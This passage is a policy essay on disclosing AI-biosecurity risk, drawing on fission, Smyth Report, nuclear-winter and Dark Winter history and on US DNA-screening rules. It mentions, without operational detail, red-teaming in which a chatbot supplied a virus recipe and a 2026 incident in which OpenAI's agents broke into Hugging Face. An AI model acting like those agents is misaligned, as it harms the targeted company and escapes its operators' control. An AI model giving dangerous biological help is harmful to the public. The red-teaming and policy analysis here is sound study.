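No public source cited here links any of these disclosures to an attack, but that does not prove they were safe. Few people attempt biological attacks, failed attempts may stay secret, and a published method remains available as equipment gets cheaper. If six disclosures each had an independent 10% chance of eventually helping an attacker succeed, there would still be a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of them would. The absence of known attacks would therefore be unsurprising even if every decision had been reckless. It also does not show that withholding details prevented any attacks.

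It is more useful to ask whether the people who could reduce the danger got what they needed in time.

| Case | When people weighed the danger | Who could reduce it | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Early in the research | Scientists in the field | Agreed containment rules |
| Mousepox | After the experiment | Vaccine and drug researchers | The published finding |
| H5N1 | Mainly after the teams had submitted their papers | Disease-surveillance and vaccine researchers | Full details after months of dispute |
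| Botulinum toxin | Before publication | Antitoxin researchers | Samples, but no public sequence at first |
| Toxic molecules | While preparing a talk | AI developers and regulators | A general warning |
| DNA screening | Before publication | Suppliers and software makers | A fix, before the public knew of the flaw |
| Mirror life | At least a decade before the capability | Scientists, funders and governments | A specific request not to pursue it |

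In the recombinant DNA, DNA screening and mirror-life cases, people made a plan while they still had choices and gave a particular group a definite task, such as containing an experiment, updating software or refusing a grant. Berg's colleagues paused their own experiments, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror life gave up a research goal, which made it harder to accuse them of seeking attention.

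The mirror life and screening cases were also easier, because mirror life is years away and a few companies could repair much of the screening flaw. The mousepox researchers had neither advantage, so better planning might not have prevented the argument. A warning about chatbots that already help novices would be more like the mousepox case, because the chatbots are in use and no single update would remove the danger.

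## How nuclear physicists and security researchers disclosed danger

Biologists have mostly decided case by case which findings to disclose. Physicists and computer security researchers have also tried to agree on rules for their whole fields, and some of those rules could help people who write about AI-bio risk.

### The fission papers

In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom and release a great deal of energy. If each split also released new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists not to publish experiments on this so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to the idea, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history that draws on letters and interviews.

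Szilard still came close to an agreement. In March, the Columbia physicists found that splitting uranium released neutrons, and they sent their results to the Physical Review. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a proposal to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to establish who had made each discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

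Joliot's team had already published its finding that neutrons were released, and it declined to hold back further results. The French never joined the agreement, so nobody broke it. After their refusal, Columbia published too. Weart gives several reasons for the French decision. Joliot disliked secrecy, and the team expected rivals to publish first, which could cost it funding for nuclear power. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and no leading American had written in support. The French also pointed to press reports about a group in Washington, apparently in the mistaken belief that the main result was already out.

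In April, the French team published an estimate that each nucleus that split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

A second attempt succeeded in June 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released papers it thought harmless and showed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so physicists risked losing less credit by waiting. The war also helped. France was collapsing as the editors considered the plan, and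 Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

Weart thinks that withholding one measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Fermi had found that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor, but German scientists wrongly concluded later that year that it was not. They turned to heavy water, which they never managed to get enough of. Nobody can know what they would have done with Fermi's result, but the episode is better evidence for withholding research than most cases of secrecy provide.

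By 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that this silence meant they must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should do the same. This account comes from the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, and it has at least one error, since it names a journal that did not exist until 1958. But the Nuclear Museum also records that Flyorov wrote to Stalin in 1942 to support nuclear research.

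Breit's committee had hidden the results but not the fact that it was hiding something. An AI company could make the same mistake if it reported biology tests for every model and then stopped. Outsiders can infer less from a gap if the company decides in advance which results it will always publish and which it never will.

### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of the bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that people who wanted the most disclosure and people who wanted the least had both supported its release. The first group thought citizens needed the facts to judge policy. The second expected thousands of project workers to start talking and wanted an official limit on what they could say.

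Smyth worked to a written rule. An item had to be useful, either because readers needed it to understand the project as a whole or because it would truly help American scientists. It also had to pass a safety test, which it could do in any of four ways:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce or guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
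- A team of 15, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The rule's wording was open to dispute. Quist, in *Declassifying Classified Information*, a guide to American secrecy rules, groups the first two safety tests into one category and the last two into another, and says that an item had to satisfy both categories. But the rule he quotes joins them with "or". If scientists could guess a fact about bomb production, but only a large laboratory could have discovered it independently, Smyth could publish it under the quoted rule but not under Quist's reading.

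Richard Tolman, scientific adviser to the Manhattan Project's director, General Leslie Groves, checked the final draft of the Smyth Report paragraph by paragraph. Groves wanted Smyth to name more of the people involved, because scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), the reviewers kept the basic nuclear physics but removed the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and work on the weapon's design. The report gave two paragraphs to the plutonium plant at Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

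Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. What his report said was true, but it gave physics too large a share, and many readers came away thinking that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. A recent article in Princeton's alumni magazine called the report a "misinformation coup". Von Hippel objected in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the report's purpose was to publish what security allowed. He is right that omission isn't falsehood, but an author who can publish only part of a subject should tell readers how much is missing. A writer on AI-bio risk could easily leave a similar false impression, because tests done at a computer are easier to run and publish than laboratory work.

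The argument over whether Smyth had revealed too much lasted for years. In 1947, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called the publication a serious breach of security. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of a translation for its scientists and engineers, who consulted it when they ran into problems. Smyth replied that the great disclosure was the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb could work. He thought publications and spies had mattered little compared with that proof and the basic principles, which scientists already knew. The Soviet Union had also built a hydrogen bomb quickly without any official American account. Public debate, meanwhile, had helped Congress place atomic energy under civilian control.

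Smyth was defending his own work, and one of his examples is weaker than he suggests. He listed a problem that had nearly stopped the Hanford plant among the major secrets he had kept. But the first version of the report alluded to it in one sentence, which Groves had removed from the Princeton edition. The Russian translators compared the two versions and noticed the deletion, which showed them that the problem was important. Editors who spot a hazardous sentence after publication may do less harm by leaving it in.

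The rule also needed revising as knowledge spread. In November 1945, Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on releasing more information. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the committee sorted topics into those to release at once, those to release when the risk of war allowed, and those to keep secret. Reviewers declassified about 500 documents before the end of 1946. Many scientists outside the project thought that number insignificant, but the government now had a procedure for reviewing what it kept secret.

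### Nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine

On 30 October 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in Parade, an American Sunday newspaper magazine, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth. He and four colleagues had written a scientific paper on this "nuclear winter", but Science did not publish it until 23 December, so the public had the conclusions nearly eight weeks before the paper itself.

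Sagan's article in Parade quickly reached more people than a specialist journal could have. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* puts Parade's circulation at more than 10 million. Sagan then debated the subject before Congress and discussed it with the Pope, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later mentioned his influence to President Reagan. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits the article with changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

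The publicity also made Sagan the public face of the warning, although by one account he was not a major scientific contributor to the paper. People's feelings about him affected how they judged the research. Some scientists resented his use of fame for advocacy, and supporters of Reagan's missile defence programme attacked him personally. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, revealed that the organisers of a related conference had hired a public relations agency in April 1983, six months before the Parade article. This made the warning look like a campaign, though it was not evidence of bad science.

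Sagan admitted to Parade's readers in *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that nobody knew how many megatons a real war would involve, but Smithsonian magazine reports that his public statements focused on the most extreme predictions. His team's original model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it could not include winds or the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn".

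The milder result did not make nuclear war safe, and some later models again found severe effects, even from smaller wars. But the public had first heard of nuclear winter in its most frightening form, so an ordinary scientific revision looked like a retreat. *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (Badash, 2009) traces the "rise and fall" of the science.

The order of publication explains at most part of the damage. Martin (1988) argues in *Nuclear winter* that political interests seem to have influenced both the models' assumptions and the criticisms of the models, so a warning that threatened a major weapons programme would have met opposition anyway. If the paper and the article had appeared on the same day, Sagan would have lost little attention, and his critics could not have fairly complained about the order.

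### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers find dangerous flaws so often that they have a routine for announcing them. When researchers reported flaws privately and waited, some software companies ignored them. When researchers published at once, companies hurried, but attackers learned about the flaw at the same time as everyone else. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise with three steps:

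1. **Report privately.** The finder gives the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker gets a head start on attackers, and the finder can expect public credit later.
2. **Allow a fixed time for repair.** Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives 90 days. The maker knows that publication is coming, so delay will be embarrassing and leave customers exposed. Finders may shorten the period if attackers are already using the flaw.
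3. **Publish.** Users learn why they should install the repair, other researchers can check it, and developers can avoid the same mistake. Some finders wait a few more weeks before giving technical details, because many users are slow to update.

The deadline gives each side a reason to cooperate. It only works, however, if somebody can make the repair.

Anthropic used a version of this procedure on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with unusually strong cyber abilities. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided against general release and gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then look for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

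Anthropic published test results, an assessment of the model's risks and descriptions of a few flaws that developers had already repaired. It withheld details of the others, more than 99% of which, by its account, were still unrepaired. For some of these, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held in April.

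A hash cannot show that a claim is true, and a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation. In one test, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The results supported Anthropic's general claim about the model's ability, but AISI did not check the claimed number of flaws. Software makers can check the flaws one at a time as they receive the reports.

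### Where the comparison with biology fails

A fixed deadline makes less sense in biology because, as Bakerlee and Alexanian pointed out, nobody can patch the human immune system. A company can sometimes repair a software flaw in days and send the repair to millions of computers. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines nearly eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. A 90-day deadline would probably expire before defenders had a remedy. DNA screening is a partial exception because suppliers use software to do it, so Microsoft's team could wait for an update before announcing the flaw it had found.

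The nuclear comparison fails for a different reason. Smyth could explain the principles of a bomb because, as he put it, building one still took "an enormous engineering and industrial effort". Weapons-grade material is scarce and governments guard it. But hospitals, universities and companies worldwide use biological knowledge and materials every day, so a writer cannot count on a similar obstacle to stop someone who has learned the principles.

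One of Smyth's safety tests allowed publication of anything that 15 people could discover in a college laboratory within a year, on the assumption that so small a team could not build a bomb. In biology, a small team with a modest laboratory is one of the attackers that specialists worry about, so a finding that would save such a team a year of work may be one that a writer should withhold. The test of whether scientists already know something also does not account for attention hazards or the danger of assembling scattered facts.

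Breit also had advantages that biologists lack. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the war had persuaded most of the people involved to withhold results. Biologists work in far more places and can post a paper online without asking an editor. The few companies that develop the most capable AI models are more like the physicists of 1940 and could plausibly agree on what to withhold. They would still face Joliot's objection that a rival outside the agreement may publish first.

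Sagan's warning about nuclear winter was easier to publish than a warning about biological harm because it contained nothing an attacker could use. It also gave governments a reason not to attack, since the smoke would harm their own people. A biological warning can make an attack seem more attractive, and some of the evidence for it may be too dangerous to publish.

### Practices that still work

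A written rule for what is public remains useful, provided that the author changes Smyth's safety tests. An organisation that publishes on AI-bio risk might adopt this one:

We publish a finding if readers need it to judge the risk or a policy and it would not give practical help to an individual or a small group. We do not publish a finding just because it is already public. A reviewer who did not write the document checks every passage, and we reconsider the rule each year.

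The first sentence requires both conditions, which avoids the confusion in Smyth's version. The organisation should publish the rule itself, so that outsiders can complain if it withholds something merely embarrassing.

Defenders who can act on a warning should also hear it first. Someone who finds a flaw in DNA screening should tell the suppliers, and someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous help should tell its developer and perhaps competing developers, whose models may do the same. The finder should still set a deadline, because a company can ignore a private warning about biology as easily as one about software. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder should go to a regulator or another authority that can force one, rather than automatically publish the details. The finder has much less leverage in countries without such an authority.

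Outside verification is harder in biology than in software, where someone can demonstrate a flaw safely on an isolated computer. To check a biological claim, outside reviewers have to rely on repeating tests of the AI model, running harmless proxy tasks and, with managed access to sensitive results, checking whether the developer's conclusions follow. Reviewers should publish what they tested and what they could not, as AISI did when it pointed out that its test network had no defenders. The developer should not choose which of the reviewers' findings become public.

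Peer review should come before publicity, but it can take months, and a warning about a product already in use may be too urgent to wait for it. In that case, researchers can ask several independent specialists for a quick review. They should release the supporting evidence, except for hazardous details, on the same day as the press announcement, and give the range of results instead of only the worst one. Journalists can then check the evidence, and a later study that finds a smaller danger will be less likely to look like a scandal.

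## Briefing policymakers

After outsiders have checked the evidence, it still has to reach officials, who may have ten minutes for it. Specialists have tried several formats, but officials may learn little about how likely the harm is from the ones that best hold their attention.

| Format | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written brief | What the evidence is, how sure the authors are and what they want | Whether the authors left out something inconvenient |
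| Hearing | What witnesses will claim on the record and how they answer a challenge | Anything too hazardous to discuss in public |
| Open letter | Who agrees on a request | How far each signatory accepts the reasons given for it |
| Closed briefing | The sensitive evidence behind a claim | Whether experts outside the room would dispute it |
| Live demonstration | That a system produced a certain result at least once | How often it does so, and what it adds to older tools |
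| Simulation exercise | How officials might cope with an event | How likely the event is |

Written briefs often open with political reassurance. The long brief from CSIS begins with a quotation from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A two-page brief by the advocacy group ARI (2026) supporting a synthesis screening bill lists a letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats, and executive orders by Biden and Trump. Legislators learn from this that they can support the bill without breaking with their party, which is useful but is not evidence about the danger.

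In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what extra authority, if any, it needed from Congress. A specialist who has prepared to discuss whether OSTP needs more authority, and what kind, will probably be more help to a senator than one who has prepared only to describe the threat.

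### The box of test tubes

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to a building next to the White House to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. A chatbot had given him a recipe, and he brought the ingredients in a small black box. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the ingredients, held in a dozen test tubes, could have caused a pandemic "if assembled correctly".

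Casagrande was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that Anthropic had approached to red-team its models. Gryphon had been working with AI developers since that February. Anthropic deserves credit for paying attention early to the danger the officials were hearing about, but it also had an interest in how the government came to understand that danger.

That December, Casagrande described the research to a Senate forum on AI in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). He explained that his team wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. The team also ran more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on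 versions that simulated older models, which did significantly worse. Based on this trend, Casagrande expected the next generation to make fewer errors.

His statement is much more careful than the box. He wrote that the red-teaming could not show whether the knowledge was enough by itself, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison "a major shortcoming" of the work so far.

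The test tubes could not make up for that. Nobody had tried to assemble their contents, and "if assembled correctly" covers all the laboratory work, which very few novices finished in the trial two years later. Casagrande also had expert colleagues who could recognise a good answer, so his success in gathering ingredients is weak evidence about what an untrained person could do. The box did show that an expert could get the ingredients. This concerns suppliers at least as much as chatbots, and an official could have acted on it without settling any argument about AI.

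Gryphon had also worked with RAND on a small exercise in which some teams planned an attack on paper with a chatbot and others used only the internet. Casagrande told the senators that the chatbot teams did significantly better on the operational parts of their plans but no differently on the science, and he called the finding preliminary. RAND later published an exercise that found no significant difference in the plans' viability. It was probably the same exercise, and if so, the senators received a more alarming result than the one RAND published.

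He also suggested that models able to "truly aid misuse" might be available within a year. Judging by later reviews and company tests, models seem to have moved toward that ability, but somewhat more slowly than he suggested.

Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* reports that the "stunt" alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger. In October 2023, six months after the briefing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered biological weapons. The timing is consistent with the briefing having had some influence, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and in July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly warned a Senate subcommittee about biological misuse. Officials can also be alarmed without changing a decision, and when they later recall what persuaded them, they may favour the most memorable meeting.

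### Demonstrations and how to check them

CivAI, a non-profit founded by two software engineers, privately shows lawmakers and government staff how people can misuse AI, and a newer demonstration covers biological attacks, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes a closed-door demonstration in April 2026, in which government-backed researchers showed House members AI models without safeguards. That demonstration mostly concerned non-biological attacks.

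Watching a chatbot answer a dangerous question is more memorable than reading a percentage, so presenters have some duty to make sure the demonstration leaves an accurate impression.

1. **Include a baseline.** Someone with similar training should attempt the same harmless task with only the internet, and the presenter should report both results. Comparing a model that has safeguards with one that has none is a different test, which shows what the safeguards do but not what AI adds to a search engine. The presenter should also report every attempt, since a system that succeeds once in ten looks identical on stage to one that always succeeds.
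2. **Bring in independent reviewers.** Two specialists who work for neither the presenter nor the AI developer should see the full material beforehand, under managed access. They should tell the officials where they disagree with the presenter. Officials can then watch a version with the hazardous content removed.
3. **Attach a remedy.** The presenter should name something the people in the room have the power to do and explain how much of the problem it would solve.

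CivAI's founders deliberately skip the third step, because they want to give policymakers a "foundational education" and not promote particular policies. This protects them from the charge of lobbying, but their audience may still draw a conclusion about policy. Josh Lowenthal, a California legislator who let CivAI imitate his voice and image, said afterwards that the presentation showed regulation "falling far behind". A realistic imitation is good evidence that such imitations are possible, but it cannot show which law would help or whether existing law already covers the harm. Presenters who don't want to recommend a policy could set out two or three options, including doing nothing yet, with the main objection to each.

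A presenter who followed the first two checks might introduce a demonstration like this (the figures are invented):

You will see one answer a chatbot gave to a harmless laboratory question. The chatbot answered correctly in six of ten attempts, and a biology student using only a search engine found the answer in four. Two outside reviewers have checked these results and think the questions were easier than real laboratory problems. Nobody has tested whether the answer would help someone working in a laboratory.

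This would be a duller opening than a box of test tubes, but it would give officials an answer when a sceptical colleague asks what they saw.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, current and former officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they acted out the government's response to a fictional smallpox outbreak. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had recently co-founded NTI, played the president. The organisers included CSIS and a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University.

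The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country and soon ran short. They also lacked reliable information about the outbreak, and federal and state leaders disagreed about who should decide what. An exercise exposes problems like these well because people discover in a few hours which facts and powers they lack. A written brief could list the same gaps, but readers might not believe in them until they tried to make a decision.

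The government expanded its smallpox defences both before and after Dark Winter. Officials ordered 40 million doses of vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. After the exercise came the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, and by the end of 2001 the government had ordered enough vaccine for every American. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. Dark Winter probably helped officials picture a smallpox attack at a time when they had new reasons to fear one.

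The dispute about the exercise concerns its designers' assumption that each infected person would, on average, infect ten others. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assumed three in a model published later that year. In *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001), Gani and Leach estimated between 3.5 and 6 from historical outbreaks.

These differences grow with every round of infection. If each case infects ten people, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round. If each infects six, it leads to 216, and if each infects three, 27. Someone who plays through the first version will find it hard to believe that tracing and isolating patients could work, and may conclude that only mass vaccination would.

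O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who helped to create the exercise, argued in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) that a lower transmission rate would have been unreasonably optimistic, because few Americans were still immune and doctors would be slow to recognise the disease. That is a reasonable argument for testing the government against a bad case, but a weaker basis for choosing a vaccination policy, because the vaccine had rare but serious side effects. The government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers but vaccinated only about 40,000.

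The designers could have kept the frightening version and run a second one at a rate of three. A decision that players made in both versions, such as settling in advance who has authority over what, would be fairly safe to act on. A policy based on a decision they made only in the first version would depend on the disputed number, and officials would need to know that. An exercise about AI-bio risk has the same weakness, with even less history to draw on. Its designers have to assume that AI helped somebody succeed, which is what experts disagree about.

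### The June 2026 letter

On 3 June 2026, technology leaders, scientists and former security officials published an open letter to legislators, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The US national commission on emerging biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) counted 69 signatories that week, and more people signed later. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA.

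The full text is in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories asked for four things:

- A legal duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA, and on makers of the machines that produce it, to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate.
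- Records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed.
- Action by Congress "this session".
- State requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws.

They were more candid about the evidence than many shorter warnings. They wrote that AI systems now beat virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence on what this means for present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". They based their concern on the trend and called the erosion of knowledge barriers "a real possibility", without giving a probability.

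They also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This is probably why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign beside Sam Altman of OpenAI. A legislator who doubts the forecasts about AI can still take the request seriously. But it would be wrong to cite the length of the list as proof that the signatories agree on the level of AI-bio risk.

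The signatories' interests differ too. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little. The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry's product. Some of the suppliers who signed already screen voluntarily and would gain if the law made their less careful competitors pay for screening as well. The request can still be a good one despite these interests, but the letter does not cover what AI companies ought to do about their own models, so a legislator should ask about that separately.

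Congress had not passed such a law by 12 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes bills from both parties in the Senate and the House and expresses hope for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

### Three years of American policy

If a good warning were enough, American policy should have become steadily stricter after 2023. It went forwards, then backwards, then forwards again.

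The 2023 executive order led OSTP to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. The framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. On 5 May, he signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the health department notice *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR. The new version was due that August but was late. The administration had included synthesis screening in its AI Action Plan in July, so screening still had official support on paper during the delay.

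Many of the people who might have written the replacement had left. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites anonymous former officials who said the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. A White House official did not address the staffing questions but called the Biden-era policy inadequate and said the administration was strengthening it.

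Closed briefings are especially vulnerable to this kind of turnover. If the officials who saw Casagrande's box of test tubes have left, their successors have only what those officials wrote down. Anyone who gives a closed briefing should leave a short written version that is safe to keep.

By the summer of 2026 there were signs of rebuilding. In July, the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that also calls for monitoring dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. OpenAI also hopes to give officials access to a version of its model for biological defence. Its staff know things about its models that nobody else does, but officials should get a second opinion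 when the company that tells them about a threat also offers the defence.

The replacement rules appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI considers them stronger than the 2024 framework in several ways. Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and flagged orders go to federal authorities. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

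But the rules apply only to people and organisations that take federal research money, and they come fully into force in October 2027. A future president can change them, and NIST's duties depend on funding. Experts gave the rules qualified approval in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

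### Why no single message gets the credit

Stricter rules followed the June letter within five months, but Trump had required them more than a year before the letter, in an order about biological research. The signatories had instead asked for a law covering every supplier, which they have not got. The letter may have hurried officials along, but no public source cited here shows whether it did.

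Explanations for the political momentum differ. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes it to security concerns shared by both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. ChinaTalk links Washington's renewed interest to the AI incidents of 2026, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That attack had nothing to do with biology, but it made warnings about advanced AI in general seem less theoretical.

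The idea of screening is also much older than chatbots. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. They describe American practice since then as "a progression of reactive steps" by government and private companies. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have initiatives, which a briefing in Washington is unlikely to have prompted. Officials had become worried about AI by 2023, and their concern might have led only to another study if specialists had not already spent two decades developing a remedy.

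This history makes it just as hard to prove that a message failed. The 2023 order lasted about 15 months, but people who learned about screening while carrying it out may have shaped later bills and standards. Both advocates and critics can usually support their view of a warning by citing a success or a reversal that followed it.

Organisers can measure smaller effects. They could ask officials a few questions before a briefing and again a month later, for instance what the trials found, how sure experts are and which step of an attack screening affects. If several offices want the same briefing, the organisers could choose at random which ones get it first, then compare both groups' answers before briefing the rest. This would show whether officials came away with an accurate understanding or only felt more strongly about the risk, but not whether a briefing changes laws.

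### A one-page brief

A written brief is the easiest format for officials to check, pass on and return to after an election. The example below is for a legislator deciding whether to support mandatory screening. Its probability, confidence level and declared interest are invented, and anyone writing a real brief would have to supply and defend their own.

> **Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders (12 November 2026)** You are deciding whether to support a law that would make every US supplier of synthetic DNA screen orders and verify customers. New federal rules cover only buyers who receive federal research money. We think it is likely (55–80%) that by the end of 2028, AI will give people with little training substantial help towards causing biological harm. Our confidence in this judgment is low because no public laboratory trial has tested this year's models. We know of no biological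 attack that AI has enabled. The strongest evidence against our claim comes from a 2025 laboratory trial, in which 4 of 77 novices with chatbots completed a demanding series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. Too few people finished to rule out a useful benefit from AI. We request that you ask the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to agree on one bill that covers all suppliers and pays for NIST to test screening software. Screening would add costs for suppliers and would probably not stop a state with its own laboratories. If a large trial of current models found no useful benefit to novices, we would withdraw our claim about AI but still support screening, which also guards against attackers who do not use AI. We would withdraw the request if tests showed that screening missed many dangerous orders or delayed much legitimate research, and suppliers could not fix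 this. One of our three authors advises a DNA supplier.

The decision comes first so that an official who has no vote on it can stop reading there. Likelihood and confidence are in separate sentences, as ODNI's rule requires. The contrary evidence is included, even though some advocates will want to cut it to save space. If it were left out, an opponent who knows about the trial would bring it up, and the official would then wonder what else was missing.

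The last part of the advice, which says what result would change the writers' minds, is the hardest to write. Writers who cannot think of such a result should ask whether they are reporting evidence or defending a position. In this example, the writers find that their request depends little on their claim about AI. Legislators should know this, because it means that a trial next year that failed to support the claim would be a poor reason to repeal the law. For another request, such as limits on what chatbots may answer, the same trial could remove most of the justification.

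The same page can work in other formats. A witness at a hearing can read out the claim and the contrary evidence before taking questions. A presenter can hand out the page before a demonstration so that officials know what to look for.

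## Informing the public and the press

Most citizens will hear about AI-bio risk through headlines and short news items, not briefs written for legislators. How they interpret this coverage depends partly on what they already think about AI.

### What people already think

The poll question closest to the subject is in the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) from Demand Progress, an American advocacy group. For this survey, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults online in September 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. It gave as examples developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Of the adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

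Someone who worries only about blackmail would have to answer yes, and so would someone who thinks a biological attack is possible but extremely unlikely. It would therefore be wrong to report that 63% of Americans expect AI to help make biological weapons. The examples also made people think of weapons just before they answered.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on a poll of more than 10,000 Americans, found that two thirds do not trust AI to be safe. Asked to explain why in their own words, they mainly said that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that nobody controls it enough. Misuse could include biological weapons, but it also covers fraud.

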